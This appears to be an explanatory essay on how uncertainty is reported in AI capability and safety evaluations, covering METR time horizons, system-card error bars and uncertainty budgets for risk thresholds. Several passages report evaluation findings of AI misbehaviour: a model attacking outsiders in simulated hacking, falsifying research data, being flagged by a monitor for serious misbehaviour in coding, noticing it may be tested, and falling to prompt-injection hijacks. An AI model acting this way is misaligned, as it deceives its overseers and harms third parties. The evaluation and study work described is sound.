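The estimates changed most for six models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of their new estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals. This is direct evidence that the intervals omit uncertainty about the curve's shape. The new curves also predicted held-out results better on all 12 of Nguyen and Fithian's measures, although for most individual models the improvement was too small to distinguish from zero. For the strongest models, the new curves nearly matched METR's, so the finding mostly concerns models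 from the GPT-4 era.

Estimates of the 80% horizon are less settled. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's figures overstate it roughly tenfold, because tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty and the hard ones lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it. METR's own alternative analyses mostly raised the 80% horizon, by up to 100%. Because published analyses disagree on whether the 80% figure should be higher or lower, a decision that depends on reliable performance shouldn't rest on it alone. Kwa thinks that estimating a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, which is more than the whole current suite contains.

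### Saturation and the upper limit

A test is saturated when the best models solve so much of it that it can no longer measure how good they are. METR's intervals give an early sign of saturation, because their upper ends move away from the estimate faster than their lower ends do. The first four rows below come from METR's January release, before it removed the regularisation, and the last row gives Cotra's figures from March.

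| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Estimate divided by lower end | Upper end divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 2.3 | 5.5 |

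The longest task in the suite takes a person no more than 30 hours, so no task tests the upper part of the interval for Opus 4.6. The fitted curve is also shallow near that limit. METR's figures imply that the predicted success rate falls only from 50% on 12-hour tasks to about 37% on 30-hour tasks. If a resample contains more of the long tasks that Opus 4.6 can do, the curve may not fall to 50% within the suite's range. The horizon recorded for that resample then comes from extending the logistic curve past the longest task, and a different formula could give a very different number. If a model solved every task, the logistic formula would give no finite best estimate, because a longer horizon would always fit the results better.

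Suppose a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above 100 hours. The interval for Opus 4.6 lies entirely below that limit, but this is not good evidence that the model's true horizon does. The lower end of the interval is more reliable because METR has many tasks shorter than five hours.

Adding more long tasks can make the interval much narrower. On the older suite, the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate. After METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the ratio fell to 2.3. But models soon became too capable for those tasks as well. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its graph in May 2026, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks.

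METR published its next major update on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) includes robustness checks and appendices on estimating task difficulty, timing people and diagnosing problems with the horizons. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added more open-ended work and tasks estimated to take people far longer than the original ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

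A 40-hour week is longer than any task in the January suite, so the new tasks supply evidence where METR had none. They also make the human times more important. Few people can spend weeks on a test task, so METR may have estimated most of the new lengths, as it did for most of the long tasks in January. If so, a shared error in those estimates would affect the strongest models most and could change the trend. Nguyen and Fithian add that difficulty may not keep rising steadily with length. The next part of the curve might be flat, as it is between 2 and 30 minutes, or unusually steep.

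The open-ended tasks address a different doubt about whether long tasks with automatically checkable answers represent research at all. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model could therefore have a week-long horizon on checkable tasks and still do poorly at choosing what to work on.

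### Whether METR or its readers confuse chance with ignorance

METR's method mostly separates run-to-run randomness from uncertainty about the estimate. The 50% is the model's success rate, and the interval shows how precisely METR knows the task length at which the model reaches that rate. METR has also been open about what the interval leaves out. In January, when METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, Kwa admitted not knowing whether the true figure was nearer 3.5 hours or 6.5.

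Many readers have been less careful. In February 2026, five days after METR added Opus 4.6 to the graph, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) said the latest results had turned the mood "from feverish to panicked". The graph does support concern about the trend, but the position of its newest point was among its least certain features. Coast FM also took the doubling of the time horizon to mean that AI gets "twice as good" every seven months, but a longer horizon has no such simple meaning, as the flat region shows.

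METR's intervals omit uncertainty about elicitation, so they don't capture all the uncertainty about what a model can do in practice. The harness alone can change the estimate. On the same tasks, o3's estimated horizon was 94 minutes in METR's old testing system and 78 minutes in its new one, and GPT-4o's was 9.2 minutes in the old system and 6.0 in the new one. Both models scored significantly higher in the old system, and METR thinks the old system's harness may have elicited slightly better performance from them.

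The interval also doesn't cover other kinds of work. METR's researchers found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark horizons with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam extrapolated the benchmark figures from a general index of capability rather than taking them from METR's measurements, and the 80% horizon is the less reliable of the two that METR publishes. Even so, a gap that large would far exceed the spread of METR's intervals, and resampling the same tasks could not reveal it.

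METR is partly responsible for how people compare models. It bootstraps each model separately, although the models attempt largely the same tasks, so the intervals don't show how much error would cancel in a paired comparison. Two models whose intervals overlap heavily may therefore differ more clearly than they appear to on the graph. Kwa says the error bars for such comparisons are a bit smaller, but still thinks it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

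METR could separate the sources of uncertainty with the data it already has. Resampling only the attempts, while keeping the tasks fixed, would show how much a rerun might change each horizon. Using the same resampled tasks for every model would give proper intervals for comparing models. METR could report the effects of different curves and human times as a separate range, since more runs would not reduce them.

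## How developers and evaluators report uncertainty

METR labels its intervals and explains at length what they omit. Most safety results come with less explanation, and the way uncertainty is reported can vary within a single document.

Developers usually describe their safety tests in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model and sets out its test results, safeguards and risk ratings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also includes results from several outside evaluators, among them AISI and Apollo Research. The text of the card expresses uncertainty in several ways:

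| Result | Items and runs | Uncertainty given in the text | Main doubt about wider meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: refusal of known jailbreaks | A fixed set of prompts | 95% confidence intervals | New attacks may differ, so half the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had kept out of training |
| OpenAI: hands-on biology knowledge | 60 questions | A second score that counts refusals as successes | Refusals may hide ability |
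| OpenAI: serious misbehaviour in simulated coding work | 54,218 tasks | Counts for two models | OpenAI's staff use the model differently from the public |
| AISI: attacks on outsiders during simulated hacking tests | 499 and 500 runs, with different instructions | Counts | The model may have realised that its targets were simulated |
| AISI: mathematics without written reasoning | Competition problems | A 95% bootstrap interval | Some problems may have been in the training data |
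| Apollo Research: falsified research data | 10,000 runs | A count | The model often mentioned that it might be in a test |

When an evaluator reports counts, readers can calculate the confidence intervals. In AISI's simulations, Astra took malicious actions in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The 95% Wilson intervals are 9.5% to 15.2% and 0.1% to 1.4%. If the runs were independent, the change in instructions had an effect much larger than sampling error could explain.

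For the coding result, OpenAI took past tasks from its own staff and had Astra and an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, each redo the last step. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol, a reduction of 53%. Assuming the flags were independent, the 95% interval for that reduction is about 30% to 69%. The interval doesn't cover possible bias from models behaving differently when they suspect a test. To address this, OpenAI repeated the comparison without the tasks where either model expressed such suspicion, and the reduction was about 57%. This check can't detect suspicion that a model doesn't express.

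### Four faults in published error bars

The simplest fault is to give no interval. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* reviewed tests of bias in hiring software and found that 75% of the results had no estimate of variability. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, reports that only 16% of 445 benchmark papers used a statistical test. (*Measuring what Matters*, the review of construct validity, covered the same number of papers and is probably the source of the figure.) Few of these were safety evaluations, but developers often use the same kinds of benchmark in their safety documents.

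An unlabeled interval is little better than none. Arawjo found that error bars in AI companies' charts nearly always extend one standard error each way, and most have no clear label. For the 100-task test, such a bar would run from 16% to 24%, while the 95% interval runs from 12% to 28%. A bar of one standard error contains the true value only about 68% of the time, but people tend to read it as nearly certain to contain that value.

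The missing label matters even more when readers compare two models. Suppose two independent scores have error bars of equal length that just touch. If the bars show one standard error, two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 16% of the time. If they show 95% intervals, this would happen about 0.6% of the time. Anthropic writes that Claude Mythos 5.1's net accuracy on factual questions was slightly below that of Mythos 5, but "within error bars". Readers can't tell how large a difference this rules out without knowing what the bars show and whether Anthropic compared the two models question by question.

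A third fault is an interval that covers only the variation between repeated runs, as on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard. Arawjo quotes a label from Anthropic's recent benchmark results: "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems." The wording suggests that Anthropic resampled the attempts at each problem and kept the problems fixed. If so, the bars show how much the score might change on a rerun, but not with new problems. The label also gives no confidence level, so the chart may have two of the faults.

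Even when an evaluator computes and labels an interval correctly, readers can mistake it for the total uncertainty, as happened with METR's time horizons.

Leaving out an interval or a label is an omission. The evaluator may still understand the difference between chance and ignorance, but a missing label makes it easier for readers to confuse them. An interval from repeated runs is correct if the evaluator claims only to describe the tasks in the test. Applying it to tasks in general is conflation, because it treats run-to-run randomness as all the uncertainty. Readers make the same mistake when they take a correct interval as the total uncertainty. The two reviews suggest that omission is much more common than conflation, though neither counted how often readers misread a correct interval.

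### Narrow intervals with cautious prose

An evaluator can reasonably reply that a narrow interval is appropriate when the question is narrow. The interval on Astra's refusals shows how reliably Astra resists prompts like those tested. Adding a guess about future attackers would make the interval much wider and obscure what OpenAI measured. The wider interval would also be less useful for comparing two models, since much of the uncertainty about future attackers applies to both.

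Evaluators often explain the remaining doubts in prose, sometimes very well. Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%, with a Wilson interval of 0.11% to 0.27%. But Astra mentioned that it might be in a test in 41% of samples at one high setting for reasoning effort, and in 51% at the highest. Because of this, and because it had only three days for testing, Apollo judged that the low rates of misbehaviour gave no substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction, despite the narrow interval.

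OpenAI includes similar warnings. After finding no attacks on the "honeypot" targets planted in a hacking test, it wrote that this did not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use. It also reports run-to-run randomness separately in some places. For hidden instructions that try to hijack an agent, it gives the chance that an attack succeeds at least once in 15 attempts, which is 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

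Developers can also allow for uncertainty by making cautious decisions. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that the model had reached Critical, the highest level in its framework for dangerous capabilities. It strengthened its safeguards before it had settled the question. A rule that requires safeguards unless the developer can exclude a capability works much like an unquantified safety margin.

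These defences work only if the warnings affect the conclusions. The LessWrong post *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* argues that several of OpenAI's conclusions go beyond its evidence, including some about what Astra cannot do. One way to check is to trace a single score to the risk rating it supports.

### From a test score to a risk rating

OpenAI rates its models on self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. One of its five tests uses 41 bugs from OpenAI's own experiments that each took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 of the 41. OpenAI notes that this is below its indicative threshold for the High level and concludes that Astra does not reach High for self-improvement.

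Sampling error alone leaves some doubt about that comparison. The 95% Wilson interval for 32 out of 41 is 63% to 88%, so a threshold between 78% and 88% would lie inside it. Each bug changes the score by 2.4 percentage points. Sampling error matters even if OpenAI's threshold refers to these particular bugs, because the risk comes from a model that can debug research in general.

Elicitation is a more serious problem. OpenAI introduces its capability tests with a warning that they give only a lower bound on capability, which can't show that a model is below a threshold. The warning is correct, but OpenAI's explanation of the rating doesn't adjust numerically for this limitation.

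Uncertainty about generalisation may favour OpenAI's conclusion. OpenAI's tests are probably easier than real AI research. For instance, OpenAI says that improving a small training run doesn't demonstrate the ability to design and operate a very large one. A model that falls short on the easier tasks will probably fall short on the harder ones too. This is a good argument for the rating, which also rests on four other tests. But without an estimate of how large either uncertainty is, a reader can't tell whether this argument outweighs the one about elicitation.

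Eleven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and rated it High for self-improvement, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports. GPT-6.2 is a different model, so its rating doesn't show that the earlier one was wrong. But if OpenAI had published a probability that the first Astra was already above the High threshold, readers would have had a better idea of how close it was.

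OpenAI accounted for one systematic uncertainty in a decision about its biology tests. Astra correctly answered 63.33% of the 60 questions on hands-on knowledge. The Wilson interval is 51% to 74%, entirely below the indicative threshold of 80%. But Astra had refused many of the questions, perhaps including some it could have answered, so OpenAI counted every refusal as a success. This raised the score to 90%, and OpenAI treated the threshold as passed. The adjustment moved the score by 27 points, more than the width of the interval.

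With the same adjustment, Astra scored above the threshold on three of the four biology tests for the High level, so OpenAI treated it as High. On the fourth, a set of 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, its adjusted score was 45.37%, compared with a threshold of 54%. The usual 95% interval for that score reaches about 55%, so Astra isn't clearly below the threshold on this test either. This uncertainty doesn't affect the rating because OpenAI had already chosen the more cautious one.

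OpenAI could bound the effect of refusals because it could count them. It has no count of the additional successes that better prompts or tools would have produced, and it described that uncertainty only in words.

### What a better report contains

A report should begin with the estimand, the quantity being estimated, because two evaluators can test the same model and measure different things. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how this happened with Claude Fable 5. When Anthropic's safeguards flagged a prompt, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, could answer instead, or the evaluator could count the refusal as a failure. Some evaluators tried to measure Fable 5 alone, and others measured what a user would get. Both are reasonable, but an error bar on one figure doesn't measure the difference between the two.

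After that, the evaluator can list every source of uncertainty in a budget. Laboratories that measure lengths, masses or voltages follow an international standard for this, the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, usually called the GUM. The person making the measurement writes an equation that links the result to everything it depends on, corrects for known biases, and gives each input a standard uncertainty, which is the standard deviation of its plausible values. If the result is $f(x_1, \dots, x_n)$ and the inputs are independent, the combined standard uncertainty $u_c$ is approximately given by

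$$u_c^2 = \sum_i \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2 u(x_i)^2$$

Each derivative measures how strongly the result responds to the corresponding input. The GUM calls an uncertainty Type A if it comes from a statistical analysis of repeated observations, and Type B if it comes from anything else, such as a manufacturer's specification or expert judgement. These labels describe the method of estimation and don't correspond to the distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty.

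The worked example of nested propagation can be written as such a budget. The model scored 20% on 100 tasks, and the developer had promised extra safeguards if a well-equipped user could exceed 50% in real use. The inputs add on the log-odds scale, so every derivative is 1. The budget below keeps the earlier assumptions and adds a term for the choice of grader, which would typically move a 20% score to about 16% or 25%.

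| Source | Estimate (log-odds) | Standard uncertainty | Type | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on 100 tasks | −1.386 | 0.25 | A | 8% |
| Choice of grader | 0 | 0.30 | A, from several judges grading the same attempts | 12% |
| Gain from better elicitation | 0.8 | 0.50 | B | 33% |
| Shift from test to real use | 0 | 0.60 | B | 47% |
| Combined | −0.586 | 0.87 | | 100% |

Readers can see that four fifths of the variance comes from judgement, and they can replace any entry they disagree with. The combined result is a median success rate of 36%, with a 95% interval of 9% to 75%.

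The GUM also has a rule for an input known only to lie within a range. If the value lies within $a$ of the estimate, and nothing suggests that one part of the range is more likely than another, the standard uncertainty is $a/\sqrt{3}$. For a shift between −1 and 1, this gives 0.58, close to the 0.6 in the budget. The rule assumes that all values in the range are equally likely, and critics of such assumptions would object that nobody knows this. An evaluator can address the objection by publishing the range alongside the standard uncertainty.

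The budget concerns an average success rate, so run-to-run randomness in single outcomes needs its own entry. A short summary for the 100-task test might look like this:

| Entry | 100-task test |
|---|---|
| Estimand | Success rate per attempt for a well-equipped user, on tasks like these in real use |
| Test score, with a 95% interval for sampling error | 20% (13% to 29%) |
| Run-to-run spread | Unknown, because each task had only one run |
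| Range for elicitation and real use, with no probabilities | 8% to 75% |
| Chance that the rate exceeds 50% | About 25% |

Admitting that the run-to-run spread is unknown is useful because readers then know not to use the score to predict what an attacker could do with ten attempts.

It also helps to state which results count towards a rating. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate section headings for the tests that OpenAI used to assess each level and for "additional informational assessments". OpenAI also describes some of its new biology tests as exploratory. In *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, Turner (2026) reports that the model's task in one of these tests is to predict 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. That is too few results for a precise estimate, so "exploratory" is a fair description.

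### What official guidance covers

The US government's draft guidance, NIST AI 800-2, covers some of the same topics. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The draft's voluntary practices have three parts: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. An evaluator who follows this order has to think about the estimand before computing an interval. The companion publication, NIST AI 800-3, provides statistical models for computing the interval.

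The draft applies to automated benchmarks, and NIST expects to write further guidelines for other kinds of evaluation. Some of the most important evidence in Astra's card did not come from automated benchmarks. OpenAI based the model's Critical rating in cybersecurity partly on tests in which experts supervised the model as it searched for unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system and then built working attacks on both.

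Guidance from NAAIMES (2026), the international network of government institutes, has a similar scope. It excludes adversarial testing of safeguards and the interpretation of results, and it refers readers elsewhere for problems specific to testing agents. Evaluators therefore get detailed help with producing a score but not with converting it into a risk rating, the step where a GUM-style uncertainty budget would be most useful.

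### Setting a margin below a threshold

A developer can use the budget to decide how far below a threshold a test score must be. Let $T$ be the log-odds of the threshold, $c$ the expected correction for elicitation and real use, and $u_c$ the combined standard uncertainty. The highest acceptable score, also in log-odds, is

$$s_{\max} = T - c - z\,u_c$$

Here $z$ depends on the chance of exceeding the threshold that the developer will accept. For a chance of 5%, it is 1.645. The sampling error depends on the score itself, so the developer has to try a few values until both sides agree. With a threshold of 50%, the results are:

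| What the developer allows for | Highest acceptable test score |
|---|---|
| Sampling error only, 100 tasks | 42% |
| The full budget, 100 tasks | 9% |
| The full budget, 400 tasks | 10% |
| The full budget, 100 tasks, with the elicitation and real-use uncertainties halved | 15% |

The margin is 8 points if the developer considers only sampling error and 41 points with the full uncertainty budget. The 9% limit is strict because the developer knows so little in this example. A developer might object that no useful model could meet it, but better evidence about elicitation and real use would raise the limit far more than 300 extra tasks would.

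The 5% is a policy choice. In the earlier example, using the safeguards meant a loss of 1 unit, and wrongly going without them meant a loss of 4. Those losses justify the safeguards whenever the chance of exceeding the threshold is above 25%. The highest acceptable score is then about 20%, which is what the model scored. If going without the safeguards could cause a catastrophe, the acceptable chance would be far below 5%.

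A fixed margin, such as 10 points for every model, is simpler and harder to manipulate than one calculated from the uncertainty budget. But it is the same for a model that evaluators have studied for months as for one they have barely tested. A margin calculated from the budget shrinks as the evidence improves, but it also gives developers a reason to choose small uncertainties. Developers could reduce this incentive by publishing the Type B entries before they run the test, or by letting an outside evaluator set them.

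Thresholds can be uncertain too. OpenAI based one of its biology thresholds on the 80th percentile of 12 experts' scores. If those experts were a random sample, there is a 7% chance ($0.8^{12}$) that all of them scored below the true 80th percentile for experts of that kind. A developer can account for this sampling uncertainty by adding the variance of the threshold to $u_c^2$. OpenAI describes the thresholds for its new tests of Critical biology capability as preliminary, and set them partly by surveying 14 outside experts. A margin can account for disagreement among those experts about where the threshold should be, but not for the possibility that the test measures the wrong ability.
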